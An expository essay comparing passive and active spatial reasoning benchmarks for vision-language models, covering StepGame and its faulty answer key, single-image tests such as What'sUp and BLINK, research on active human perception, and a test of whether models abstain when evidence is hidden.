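# Why spatial reasoning benchmarks built on fixed text, images or video fall short of testing spatial understanding

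## What makes a spatial test passive or active

Spatial reasoning is the ability to work out where things are, how far apart they are and what a scene looks like from another position. AI researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers for comparing systems. Most of these systems are now vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. Developers are building such models into robots and wearable assistants. A robot in an unfamiliar room has to decide which way to point its camera before it can reason about what is there, but most spatial benchmarks don't require the model to make that decision.

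There are at least four ways to ask a model whether a mug on a shelf is nearer the door or the window. A researcher can describe the room in text, stating that a three-metre shelf runs from the door to the window and that the mug stands one metre from the door end, so the model only has to subtract. The researcher can instead supply a photograph showing the door, shelf, mug and window. The model then has to recover distances from a flat picture, in which far gaps look smaller than near ones, but the photographer has chosen a viewpoint that shows everything it needs. A recorded walk-through spreads the same evidence over time, with the door in the opening seconds, the mug halfway through and the window near the end, and the model has to join them into one layout. In the fourth version, the researcher supplies only a room. The model starts somewhere inside it, perhaps facing a bookcase, and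 can turn, step forward and look again until it is ready to answer.

In a passive benchmark, someone fixes the evidence, such as a written description, photograph or recording, before asking the model anything. In an active benchmark, such as one where the model explores a room, the model's own actions determine what evidence it receives. A passive test can be harder than an active one, since a model that would spot a mug at once in a small room might fail when given a confusing written description.

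Each view from inside the room is egocentric, meaning relative to the observer's own position and heading, as in "the mug is ahead and to the left." The question about the mug is allocentric, meaning it concerns a fixed frame, such as a map, in which the mug, the door and the window keep their places however the observer turns. Much of any spatial test consists of turning egocentric views into an allocentric layout. This is harder under partial observability, when no single observation shows everything the question depends on. The recording and the room are both partially observable, so partial observability does not by itself make a test active. In the recording, the person filming the walk-through had already decided where to go.

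### The distinction in notation

Let Q be the question, o the observations and Y the answer. A passive test has the form

Y = M(Q, o)

where M is the model in its role as reasoner. Somebody else chose o, whether by writing it, photographing it or filming it.

An active test adds another function. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking in Space*, define it for ActSpace-Bench, a benchmark in which a model moves among real photographs of indoor scenes. The model begins with a single view, o₀. At each step t an exploration policy π, the rule that decides the next action given what the model has seen so far, selects

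aₜ = π(Q, o₀, …, oₜ)

and aₜ is either a movement, which brings a new observation, or the decision to answer. Exploration ends with that decision, or else when the model has used up its step budget B, the largest number of actions it may take before it must answer. Then

Y = M(Q, o₀, …, oₙ), with n ≤ B.

The reasoner M is the same function as before, but the policy π now selects its observations one at a time, basing each choice on the earlier views, and also determines how many to collect. In an active benchmark, the same model usually serves as both M and π. The policy matters only if the opening view is not enough to answer the question. Liu and colleagues therefore built each question so that the starting view omits some of the objects involved, but some path within the budget shows them all.

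A single score for exploration and reasoning can hide which of the two a model does badly. Suppose a model finds the mug, the door and the window in six rooms out of ten, and answers correctly nine times in ten when it has found them. Ignoring lucky guesses (though a model can often guess well from the wording of a question alone), it scores 54% on an active test. A model that finds the objects in nine rooms out of ten and reasons correctly six times in ten also scores 54%. A passive test would score the two models 90% and 60%, ranking the worse explorer higher. A developer who wanted to improve either model would need to know which function had failed, so Liu and colleagues also score each model on views from a random walk and from an ideal route.

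### What the policy has to do

Some abilities can be tested only through π. The model has to choose where to look. After seeing the door, for example, it can turn towards the wall that might hold a shelf, or it can leave the room and waste steps. It also has to judge sufficiency, meaning whether the views so far are enough to answer the question, and it has to stop. Judging and stopping are separate abilities, since a model may have all three objects in view and keep wandering, or may stop confidently after seeing a different mug on a different shelf.

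If there is no mug, the model should abstain, meaning it should answer that the evidence does not settle the question. A passive test can also call for abstention, for instance when a photograph crops out the window, but then the model only has to notice that information is missing. In a room, it also has to decide whether looking further would provide that information.

Passive tests can also involve memory and revision, since a long video requires memory and a written description can correct itself partway through. Active tests demand more of both. In ActSpace-Bench, the model keeps the starting image and the eight most recent frames, and for older steps it has only a text record of its moves and positions. A model that passes the door at step 3 and finds the mug at step 20 no longer has the frame from step 3, so it must have worked out where the door was before it saw the mug. A model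 in an active test can also go back and check an estimate it doubts, while a model watching a recording can change its answer but cannot get another view.

Liu and colleagues go further and claim that a passive benchmark cannot include questions about where an object lies relative to the observer's starting position, because the observer never moves. That is true of a single photograph but seems wrong for a recorded walk-through, whose camera has a starting position.

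*ActiView* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an active test by the definition above, but only weakly. It asks 325 questions about 314 photographs and restricts how much of each photograph a model can see. In the zooming version, the model receives the whole picture at low resolution and selects regions to enlarge; in the shifting version, it receives one cropped part and may ask for others. When zooming, the model selects all its regions at once and then answers, so π acts once and cannot use what it uncovers to choose another region. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, averaged 66.4% over the two versions, against 84.67% for people. Given the clues that human annotators had marked as relevant, it reached 73.54%. On those figures, failure to find the clues explains perhaps seven of the eighteen points between GPT-4o and people, and the rest comes from how the model used them.

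### Looking as something an observer does

The idea that perception includes action is decades older than vision-language models. The psychologist James Gibson set out an influential version of it, the ecological view of perception, in 1979. In his view, the organ of sight is the eye in a head on a body that stands on the ground, and an unconstrained observer looks around, walks up to anything interesting and moves around it to see its other sides. Movement matters because it exposes information, and Gibson had written in 1967 that passive movement, which observers do not produce themselves, should be enough for that.

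Ruzena Bajcsy made the case for active sensing in computer vision in *Active Perception* (1988), which criticized most work on machine perception for static analysis of passively sampled data. "We do not just see, we look," Bajcsy wrote, noting that pupils adjust, eyes converge, and people move their heads or put on spectacles. Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2016), in *Revisiting Active Perception*, defined an active perceiver as one that knows why it wishes to sense, then chooses what to perceive, and determines how, when and where to do so. This definition excludes any fixed, prespecified control loop, so a security camera that sweeps a car park on a timer does not qualify, even though it moves.

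Their example is a robot making a salad, which needs a knife but cannot see one because it is behind a bowl. The robot has to move, or move the bowl. They also imagine a program that recognises knives in images with 90% success. That is excellent for someone searching a database of pictures, but a robot using the same program would act on the wrong object one time in ten. This is an early version of the worry that accuracy on images someone else collected may be a poor guide to how a system will do when it has to act.

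In the experiment cited most often on this subject, Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) reared kittens in the dark and then placed them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked freely, and its movements pulled the other, which could not walk, along a matching path, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked told the two sides apart, while the passengers gave no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that self-produced movement is crucial to developing visual skills.

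Other laboratories had trouble repeating the result. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues suspected that the kittens carried in the carousel had paid less attention. They gave some immobile kittens toy cars to watch, racing around a track, and these kittens did learn to discriminate depth. If Walk and colleagues are right, learning in the carousel depended on attention, and walking was one way to keep the kittens attentive.

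### Whether exploring helps people learn a place

Kittens developing depth perception are very different from adults learning the layout of a building. The psychologists Elizabeth Chrastil and William Warren reviewed the evidence on adults in *Active and passive contributions to spatial learning* (2012). They found it "decidedly mixed" on whether people learn more about a city by walking around it than by riding in a taxi. Part of the problem is that "active" covers five different things: the commands that move the body, the sensations of movement from muscles, joints and the inner ear, attention, decisions about where to go, and mental manipulation of spatial information. Most experiments had varied several of these at once.

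Chrastil and Warren looked separately at walking, attention and deciding one's own path. They found that walking helped people acquire survey knowledge, a map-like grasp of distances and directions that lets a person take a shortcut they have never walked before. Attention also helped, but they found little evidence that deciding one's own path did. In one study from 1995, people who steered through a virtual environment later found their way better than people who had watched a video. In another, from 1997, explorers and people who only watched their screens pointed to landmarks equally well. When two of the researchers behind these conflicting results worked together, the watchers did better than the explorers in one experiment and equally well in the next. In a study of children, however, those who explored a playhouse themselves found new shortcuts better than those whose parents led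 or carried them.

Chrastil and Warren then ran an experiment that the literature lacked, reported in *Active and Passive Spatial Learning in Human Navigation* (2013). Wearing headsets, 112 people spent ten minutes exploring a virtual hedge maze to learn the positions of eight objects. Some walked, some rode in a wheelchair and some sat and watched the scene move. In each group, some people chose their own route and others followed routes matched to those of the people who had walked freely. The maze then vanished, and each participant had to walk straight from one object to the remembered place of another. The table gives the error in the direction they set off, averaged over eight pairs of objects. A disoriented person would average 90°.

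| How people moved | Chose their own path | Followed a path |
|---|---|---|
| Walked | 71° | 68° |
| Rode in a wheelchair | 75° | 75° |
| Watched the scene move | 84° | 78° |

Walkers did better than watchers, but choosing a path rather than following one made no detectable difference to the direction or length of the shortcuts. The people who followed a path even drew better sketch maps overall, though they had also scored higher on a separate map-reading test. The benefit of walking was modest. It only just reached statistical significance, and Chrastil and Warren had added participants to two of the groups after a preliminary analysis. They had also predicted that choosing would matter more for learning routes and the network of paths between places than for learning distances and directions, so the shortcut result does not show that choosing has no effect on learning routes or path networks.

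Psychologists still treat the question as open. *Active and passive exploration for spatial knowledge acquisition* (2023), which pooled 128 effect sizes from 33 experiments, also describes the earlier findings as mixed.

AI researchers tend to cite this work as though its findings all agreed. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Theory of Space* that people understand a space much better when they explore it themselves than when they are shown it, "even when observations are identical". They cite Held and Hein along with Chrastil and Warren's review and experiment, but the experiment does not support that claim. Choice made no difference to people's shortcuts when nothing else varied, and the gain came from walking, which supplies information that a video does not. Liu and colleagues likewise assert that people acquire spatial understanding through exploration and not from a fixed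 set of views, but the two works they cite for this, VSI-Bench and MMSI-Bench, are benchmarks for AI models.

This does little to weaken the case for active benchmarks, which never depended on how people learn. Bodily information about distance and turning was the part of activity that most clearly helped people, and a researcher can give a model similar information directly. ActSpace-Bench gives the model its displacement and its position relative to the start after each move, and a researcher could attach the same figures to a recorded video. Choice matters to a benchmark because a model choosing its own path can fail to find what it needs to see. Chrastil and Warren wanted to know whether choosing a path improves what a person learns from the views along it, so they matched the paths and excluded the seven people who had failed to find all eight objects. All seven had been choosing their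 own way. Excluding them was correct for that experiment, but an active benchmark is meant to count such failures.

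## Spatial relations in written descriptions: StepGame and its relatives

A written spatial test names each object and gives its position relative to another, so the model only has to combine the relations, not find the objects. In most of these tests, a program generates a small scene, describes it in sentences and works out the answer from the layout, so researchers can produce thousands of items without writing them by hand.

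bAbI, an early and much-used example, is a set of twenty question-answering tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) published in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. They took software testing as their model and kept the tasks simple enough that anyone who reads English could score 100%. Two of the twenty are spatial. In the positional task, a program puts three coloured shapes on a five-by-five grid, states how two pairs of them relate and asks yes-or-no questions about the remaining pair. If the red square is below the blue square and to the left of the pink rectangle, for example, then the blue square is not below the pink rectangle. The path-finding task has five sentences about the rooms of a house, three of them decoys. If the bathroom is north of the bedroom and the bedroom is north of the hallway, the way from the bathroom to the hallway is "south, south", wherever the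 kitchen happens to be.

Several neural networks trained on bAbI learned to answer almost every item in its positional reasoning and path finding tasks. Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022) found that these scores were weak evidence of spatial reasoning, because many test items also appeared in the training data. The overlap was 23.2% in the positional task and 80.2% in path finding after they removed the decoys. They built *StepGame* as a replacement.

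### Building and solving a StepGame item

To make a StepGame item with k links, a program arranges k + 1 letters in a chain and randomly gives each neighbouring pair one of eight directions (left, right, above, below or the four diagonals). It then picks two of the letters for the question, writes one sentence per link and shuffles the sentences. Shi and colleagues collected the wording by showing crowdworkers pictures of two entities and asking for new descriptions until no more came in, which gave them 23 to 27 ways of expressing each direction. Some use compass points, and others put one letter at the centre of a clock face and the second at two o'clock.

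Suppose a story has two sentences, "A is to the left of B" and "C is above B", and the question is where C lies relative to A. Put B at the origin, (0, 0). Every direction in StepGame has a fixed offset of one grid square, so left is (−1, 0) and above is (0, 1). That makes A = (−1, 0) and C = (0, 1), and

C − A = (0, 1) − (−1, 0) = (1, 1).

Both coordinates are positive, so C lies up and to the right of A. For a longer chain, the solver likewise adds the offsets between the two letters and keeps only the sign of each total, so (−3, 0) counts as left just as (−1, 0) does. Each coordinate can be negative, zero or positive, which gives nine possible answers (one of them "overlap") and a chance score of 11.1%.

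StepGame's answers can depend on its one-square convention. Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, object that people do not talk this way, since "A is east of B" ordinarily means that A is somewhere further east, at no particular distance or angle. If "left" means only "further left" and "above" only "higher up", the two sentences about A, B and C don't determine where C is relative to A. If a story says that A and C are both to the left of B, StepGame puts them on the same square and counts "overlap" as the correct answer, but in ordinary usage the story doesn't settle where A is relative to C.

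To make items harder, Shi and colleagues add distractor sentences of three kinds. In the example, "D is below A" would add an irrelevant branch to the chain, and "E is to the right of F" would describe letters not connected to it. The third kind adds a second route to the answer. If G is above A and C is to the right of G, going from A to C through G also gives (1, 1). The story now has six sentences in random order, and the model has to find two that are enough to answer the question.

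Longer chains are harder because mistakes accumulate. A solver that gets each link right 95% of the time would get ten links in a row right only about 60% of the time. But StepGame's "ten-step" questions mostly need far fewer than ten steps because the program picks the two letters in the question at random, as Cohn and Blackwell (2026) point out in *QSTRBench*. Eleven letters make 55 pairs, of which ten are direct neighbours and only one is ten links apart. The average distance is four links. McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025) corrected this in *DecompSR*, where the chain never returns to a square it has visited and the stated number of steps is the number the question needs. They also extended the chains to 100 steps. The language models they tested handled changes of wording fairly well and added length much less well.

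### Early scores and a faulty answer key

Shi and colleagues trained six neural networks on chains of one to five links without distractors, then tested them on chains of up to ten links with distractors. Five were existing designs whose average scores on bAbI's two spatial tasks ranged from 74% to 99%. On StepGame, their averages ranged from 16% to 41% for chains of up to five links, and none scored above 13% at ten links. The score of the sixth, which they designed for the task, fell from 86% at one link to 21% at ten.

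Large language models did not do much better at first. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a few worked examples but no special training, and it got 55% of one-link items and 32% of five-link items right. Its successor, GPT-4, correctly answered every one-link item but only a quarter of the ten-link items, on a small sample of twenty items per length.

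Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) obtained that GPT-4 result in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, after checking StepGame's 214 sentence templates and finding 14 of them wrong. Several templates for "right" had the two letters the wrong way round. One template mentioned the same letter twice and never named the other. Another, describing a letter above and to the right of its neighbour, was used for three different directions, so the sentence didn't show which one the answer key assumed. Among ten-link items, 54% contained at least one faulty sentence, rising to 74% with distractors.

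Fewer answers were wrong than those figures suggest, because a faulty sentence doesn't change the answer if it lies off the path between the two letters, or if it moves the end point without changing its direction from the start. Yang and colleagues checked 1,000 items by hand and found a wrong answer in 107. A network trained on StepGame outscored their own more accurate system on short chains, which they attributed to the network having learned the errors in the answer key.

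### Leaving the reasoning to a program

Yang and colleagues found those 107 errors because their system splits the task in two. GPT-3 translates each sentence into a formal fact, so that "C is directly north east of D" becomes top_right("C", "D"). A logic program then does the spatial reasoning, using essentially the rule from the worked example, that a letter's location is its neighbour's location plus an offset. On bAbI this raised GPT-3's score from 66% to 100% on positional reasoning and from 21% to 100% on path finding. On StepGame the system scored between 88% and 94% at every chain length, and almost all of its apparent errors were due to mistakes in the answer key.

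With the answer key corrected, Li and colleagues ran the same combination of GPT-3 and a logic program and found two mistakes in 1,000 items, both caused by GPT-3 parsing a sentence incorrectly. They then replaced GPT-3 with a simple lookup that matched each sentence to its template. The lookup and the logic program together answered every item correctly, though the lookup would fail on any wording outside its list.

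So GPT-3 could read the sentences but had trouble chaining them. Li and colleagues located the problem more precisely by prompting GPT-4 to search for a sequence of sentences linking the two letters before doing any arithmetic. GPT-4 then scored between 85% and 100% on chains of three to ten links, compared with 25% to 55% when it answered directly.

### Newer models

*Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2026) reports the most recent StepGame scores for a large commercial model. The model tested was GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. In a second condition, the model extracted the relations, a program arranged the letters on a grid, and the model answered from the part of the grid relevant to the question.

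| System | 1 link | 5 links | 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built network, original test with distractors (Shi and colleagues) | 86% | 31% | 21% |
| GPT-4, corrected test without distractors (Li and colleagues) | 100% | 40% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 answering from the sentences (Rajpal and colleagues) | 99% | 79% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 answering from a grid (Rajpal and colleagues) | 92% | 86% | 84% |
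| Template lookup and logic program, corrected test (Li and colleagues) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The grid helps on long chains but hurts slightly on the shortest ones, presumably because the model sometimes extracts a relation incorrectly and so misses an item it could have answered directly.

The 58% probably understates what models of that generation could do, because Rajpal and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 with its reasoning setting at "none", which left it little room to work through a chain before answering. That can make a large difference. On Cohn and Blackwell's 1,806 questions about spatial and temporal relations, GPT-5.1 used an average of 24 tokens (word fragments) per question and got 22% right, while GPT-5.2 used 1,845 and got 89% right. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every question about compass directions right, but those questions combine at most two relations. Even with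 reasoning, a model can do worse on longer chains. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model that reasoned before answering, fell from 94% at one link to 50% at ten.

Very small models remain near chance on StepGame. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026), a small model scored between 13% and 15% both before and after training on single-step direction questions. Training it on a full table of how pairs of directions combine raised its score to 18%.

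### Shapes in blocks and furniture in rooms

Other written tests go beyond direction. *SpartQA* (Mirzaee, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues, 2021) used a grammar and reasoning rules to generate descriptions of scenes in which shapes lie inside blocks. Objects can touch, contain one another, or be near or far. Li and colleagues complain that the prose is so clumsy that it tests something other than spatial reasoning, because a reader has to keep "medium orange apple number one" apart from "medium orange apple number two" before thinking about where either of them is. Scores on SpaRTUN, an updated version, fit the complaint. Rajpal and colleagues measured GPT-5.1 at 70% from the text and 72% with a grid. The grid helped much less than it did on StepGame, and the models they tested also extracted relations less accurately from SpaRTUN's sentences.

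Li and colleagues wanted descriptions that sound more like ordinary speech and relations without fixed distances. They took furnished square rooms from a 3D simulator, chose a few large objects in each and had a program write out some of the relations between them. In one kitchen, the fridge is in the north-east, the counter in the north-west, the dining table in the centre and the shelving unit in the south-west. The reader imagines standing at the door in the south wall, looking in, and has to say where the fridge is relative to the shelving unit. The answer is in front and to the right. Much of the difficulty is translating between an allocentric frame (the compass) and the view from the door, and GPT-3.5 did worse when the story used one frame and the question used the other.

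Such a story can allow more than one answer, so Li and colleagues wrote a checker that accepts any relation consistent with the story. On yes-or-no questions about 100 rooms, GPT-4 was the best of three OpenAI models, and accuracy fell as the number of objects rose from three to seven. Accuracy generally improved when the story stated more relations among the same objects, which made the text longer but left less to infer.

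### What the written format settles in advance

All these tests have the passive form Y = M(Q, o), where o is a tidy list of facts. In the example of the mug on the shelf, the relevant objects have already been chosen and each relation sorted into a category such as "left" or "two o'clock". A model that had to look at the room itself might have to classify a mug that is slightly to the left of the door and mostly behind it.

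When a written test includes distractors, the model already has every sentence and only needs to ignore some of them. It can reread the text without using up a limited number of steps, so the task may resemble a search but doesn't require one.

These tests also give no credit for asking for more evidence. StepGame's grid guarantees a single answer. The room test contains open questions, but it accepts any consistent relation, so a lucky guess at a "where is it" question counts as much as a deduction. Cohn and Blackwell come closest to testing whether a model recognises that information is missing. If x is due north of y, and y is due south of z, then x may be north of z, south of z or in the same place, and only the complete list counts as correct. But the model can't find out which of the three is true. Text tests can let a model explore, and models do well in the text world they explore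 in *Theory of Space*, but the tests in this family don't allow exploration.

Written descriptions can be defended as a test because they isolate the composition of relations from perception. GPT-4 answers every one-link item but only a quarter of the ten-link items, so poor vision cannot be the cause, and better image processing would not fix it. This defence seems right to me as far as it goes, and the logic-program experiments strengthen it, because replacing one component showed where the errors arose.

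The isolation is imperfect, though. GPT-4 mainly struggled to find the chain among shuffled sentences, a problem that someone walking through a room rarely has, because they see neighbouring things one after another. High scores also need careful interpretation, since the lookup and logic program that answer every corrected StepGame item could not tell left from right in a photograph.

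## Spatial relations in a single image: What'sUp, BLINK and tests of missing evidence

A model given a photograph has to work out the spatial relations that a StepGame story states outright. To relate a mug to a shelf, for example, it must find both, judge roughly where each one is, and decide whether people would call the mug "on" the shelf or "in front of" it.

### Photographs that differ only in the relation

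Many photographs make poor test items because a model can guess the answer without looking. Mugs usually stand on tables, for example, so "on the table" is often right. Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022) reduced this problem by building their benchmark, *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (VSR), from pairs of everyday photographs. Both photographs in a pair showed, say, a cat and a laptop, and an annotator completed the sentence "The cat is ___ the laptop" with a relation from a fixed list that was true of one photograph and false of the other. Each sentence gives two items, one per photograph, which the model has to label true or false. VSR has 10,972 items covering 66 relations, from "under" to "facing away from".

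Two people who had not seen the labels answered 95.4% of a 500-item sample correctly. The best of the four models tested reached 70.1% after training on VSR's own training items, where guessing would score 50%. The models had most trouble with relations that depend on which way something faces.

People do not always use "left" in the same way. In one VSR photograph, a potted plant is to the left of a bench for the viewer but to the right for anyone sitting on the bench. The sitter's description uses the bench's intrinsic frame, which is set by the way the bench faces. Liu, Emerson and Collier counted a caption as true if it held in either the viewer's frame or the object's. Among true captions about left and right, 84% were true only for the viewer and 11% only for the object. Under this rule, annotators don't have to follow an unnatural convention, but "left of the bench" and "right of the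 bench" can both be true of the same plant. A correct answer therefore doesn't always show that the model has located the objects correctly.

For tighter control, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) took their own photographs for What'sUp, the benchmark introduced in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* It has 205 sets of four photographs, shot from a tripod with almost the same lighting and background. Each set shows the same two objects in four arrangements. In about half the sets, an object is on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table or chair. In the rest, one object is in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of another on a black tabletop. Dogs lie under tables more often than on them, so Kamath and colleagues used treats to coax a dog onto a table. The model sees one photograph and picks from four captions that differ only in the preposition.

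Because the photographs come in sets of four, Kamath and colleagues could also score models more strictly than one photograph at a time. They gave a point for each pair of opposites, such as "mug on table" and "mug under table", in which a model got both photographs right, and a point for each set in which it got all four right. A model that always picks the usual arrangement gets a quarter of the photographs right but no pairs and no sets. Random guessing would get one set in 256 right.

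The best of 18 models got 47.8% of the photographs right, and half of the models scored below 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. All of them did very poorly on pairs and sets. The human figure of 100% comes from volunteers who looked at 100 items and judged whether the correct caption was the obvious choice, so it shows that the photographs are clear but is not quite a test score. Kamath and colleagues suggest that training data may be a cause of the models' low scores, since only about 0.2% of captions in a large collection of captioned web pictures contained a spatial preposition such as "under" or "left of".

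Researchers still use What'sUp, now mostly to find out how models arrive at their answers. A vision-language model cuts a picture into patches and gives each one a position code, a set of numbers recording where in the picture it came from. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) mirrored the horizontal part of these codes without changing any pixels. On left-right questions from CV-Bench, another set of spatial questions about pictures, three open models' answers then matched the ones they gave when the picture itself was mirrored 84% to 93% of the time. That range overstates the match a little, because the questions have only two options and any disturbance that changes the answer counts as agreement. Randomly shuffling the codes also changed many answers.

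These models take left and right from the picture, but they may not do the same for up and down. Cui and colleagues cite a comparison of 14 models in which every capable model based its left-right answers on the image, while answers about vertical relations largely followed prior expectations. If that is right, What'sUp's odd arrangements are the valuable ones, because a model can guess that a mug is on a table without using the photograph.

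### Depth, height and awkward viewpoints

Prepositions are a coarse way to ask about space, and *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) favours questions that are hard to answer from a verbal description of the picture. It turns 14 classic computer vision problems into 3,807 multiple-choice questions, most of which people can answer within seconds. In one task, the model says which of two marked points in a picture is closer to the camera. In another, it sees a point marked in one photograph and has to find the same point in a second, taken from a different position or in different light. In a third, it sees two frames from a video of an object and says whether the camera moved left or right. The spatial-relation task reuses items from VSR, and a few tasks, such as matching paintings by style, have little to do with space.

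People averaged 95.70% on BLINK, while GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 51.26%. Guessing would score about 38%. Fu and colleagues also tested specialist programs built for single tasks, which beat GPT-4V by 38.7 percentage points on judging depth and by 62.8 points on matching points between photographs. So the evidence was in the pictures and GPT-4V failed to use it, which is a failure of the reasoner M in Y = M(Q, o).

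Shortcuts work less well on *3DSRBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which has 2,772 questions about height, location, orientation and relations among several objects. Some height questions use photographs in which the camera looks down on a scene, so the object nearer the top of the picture is lower in the room. To balance left and right, Ma and colleagues added a mirror image of each photograph. They also asked the model each question several times with the options in a different order, and gave credit only if it was right every time.

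Under this scoring, guessing afresh each time scores 20.9%, while guessing once and sticking to that guess scores 45.8%. GPT-4o got 44.2% on the real photographs, no better than consistent guessing. The best general commercial model reached 52.0%, a smaller model trained for spatial questions reached 60.3%, and people reached 95.7%.

Ma and colleagues also rendered the same 3D scenes with a level camera at a person's height and with a camera that was tilted, near the floor or high up. GPT-4o's score fell from 51.2% with the first camera to 44.3% with the second, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 59.9% to 49.5%, although the scene was clearly visible in both. People usually hold cameras level and at head height and frame what interests them, and most of the photographs in VSR and 3DSRBench come from a collection of such pictures. A system that collects its own views, such as a robot with a camera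 on its arm, will often see a room from positions that photographers don't use.

All these scores belong to models from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in November 2026 on 2,876 questions about single images. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 65.6% in at least one of three tries, and also led on counting, with 27.5%. These scores are a limited measure of spatial reasoning, partly because about 71% of the questions concern reading text or structured material such as charts. Su and colleagues also removed questions that models already answered easily, so the benchmark shows where weaknesses remain but not how often a model misreads an ordinary picture.

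### What one picture leaves open

A camera records the direction light arrives from but not how far it has travelled. An object of size s that faces the camera at distance d covers a visual angle of

θ = 2 arctan(s / 2d)

so the angle depends only on the ratio of size to distance. A 1 m object at 2 m and a 2 m object at 4 m both have s/2d = 0.25, and both cover 28.1°. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the object's length in the picture is 1,000 × s/d, which is 500 pixels for each of them. A 10 cm toy at 20 cm would also measure 500 pixels.

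Photographs usually contain other clues, or people would not do as well as they do. Suppose both objects stand on a flat floor and the camera is level, 1.5 m up. The horizon then marks camera height in the picture. The 1 m object stays wholly below it and the 2 m object rises above it, so the picture shows which is taller. The foot of the farther object also appears higher in the picture, 375 pixels below the horizon against 750 for the nearer one. Vision-language models can learn this pattern and apply it where it doesn't hold. Cui and colleagues note that the models' judgments of depth can follow height in the image. The rule fails for a lamp hanging from the ceiling, and if a sofa hides the floor, nobody can see where the objects stand.

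Moving the camera 1 m forward resolves the ambiguity, because the smaller object is then 1 m away and covers 1,000 pixels, while the larger is 3 m away and covers 667. An active benchmark lets a model make this move, but a model given one photograph can only recognize that it needs another view.

Single-image benchmarks rarely test whether a model notices missing evidence, because their builders remove doubtful items. Liu, Emerson and Collier had at least three further people check each VSR caption and dropped about one in seven for lack of agreement. About 70 of the 100 disputed captions they examined were open to more than one reading. Kamath and colleagues cleared the background of their photographs so that each relation would be unambiguous. Su and colleagues kept a question only if the image alone settled it and three annotators all answered it correctly. These precautions are sensible,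 since a question without an agreed answer is hard to mark, but they mean that "cannot tell" is never the right answer and a model loses no marks for always giving a definite one.

Restoring the disputed VSR captions would not help much in testing missing evidence, because much of the disagreement was about what words mean, such as how close counts as "near". Such a test has to hide evidence deliberately.

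### Hiding the evidence, or bending it

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing Isn't Knowing* with 240 computer-generated rooms, where they knew the size and position of every object and could put the camera anywhere. Their test, SpatialUncertain, makes a view unreliable in two ways.

In the occlusion items, a program places a piece of furniture between the camera and a target object, then divides the number of target pixels still visible by the number that would show without the obstacle. If the share is below 5%, the target counts as fully hidden. If a cabinet hides an ottoman in this way, the question of whether the ottoman is visible still has an answer, but the right response to "is it left of the lamp?" is "cannot determine". For partly hidden objects, Zhang, Wang and colleagues kept only questions that human reviewers could answer from what was showing.

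In the perspective items nothing is hidden, but the model has to compare the physical size of two objects of the same kind, such as two paintings, when the camera is much closer to one of them. By the formula above, a 1 m painting at 2 m measures 500 pixels and a 1.2 m painting at 4 m measures only 300, so the smaller painting looks much larger. In other items the two objects are identical but look different. The lines of a shared wall can sometimes reveal the true proportions, so the researchers count a correct comparison as correct, count one that follows the appearance as an error, and report abstentions separately.

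The table gives the results for the eight models. The first two columns of figures concern occlusion, and the other three concern perspective.

| Model | Right on answerable questions | Abstains when the answer is hidden | Judges size by appearance | Picks the useful view when asked | Answers correctly, or abstains and then picks the useful view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6% | 42.0% | 65.6% | 24.6% | 5.6% |
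| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0% | 45.5% | 55.2% | 20.7% | 3.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9% | 8.3% | 65.7% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% | 35.6% | 39.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% | 63.5% | 53.7% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% | 61.1% | 70.9% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% | 57.7% | 18.5% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% | 68.4% | 50.3% | 24.8% |
| Random choice | 32.3% | 23.3% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |

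The models abstained only slightly more often as the target disappeared, and the increase varied widely between models. GPT-5-mini abstained on 8.4% of the questions whose answer was hidden. The models were good at identifying whether the target was visible, so they could apparently detect that the ottoman was out of sight and still answer which side of the lamp it was on. GPT-4o abstained most often, but more than half of its abstentions were on questions it could have answered.

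When perspective was misleading, seven of the eight models answered according to appearance more than half the time, and did so more often as the distortion grew. The problem was not an artefact of rendered rooms, as it also appeared in photographs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected 35 pairs of real objects and photographed each pair from two positions, so that a different object was nearer in each picture. GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers about which object was larger on 30 of the 35 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 23, always choosing the object that looked larger. The test doesn't require measuring the objects, because two opposite answers about the same pair cannot both be right.

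The last two columns come closest to testing exploration. When asked outright which of five views would best settle the question, GPT-5.4 picked the right one 70.9% of the time. In the harder version, it first saw only the misleading view and received the five views only if it abstained from answering. It scored 28.5%, slightly below random choice. In the table's source figures, GPT-5.4 gave the correct size on 15.6% of the misleading views and abstained on 16.7%. To reach 28.5%, it must have picked the useful view after roughly three-quarters of its abstentions. It answered the remaining two-thirds of the questions wrongly, so it never received the five views for them.

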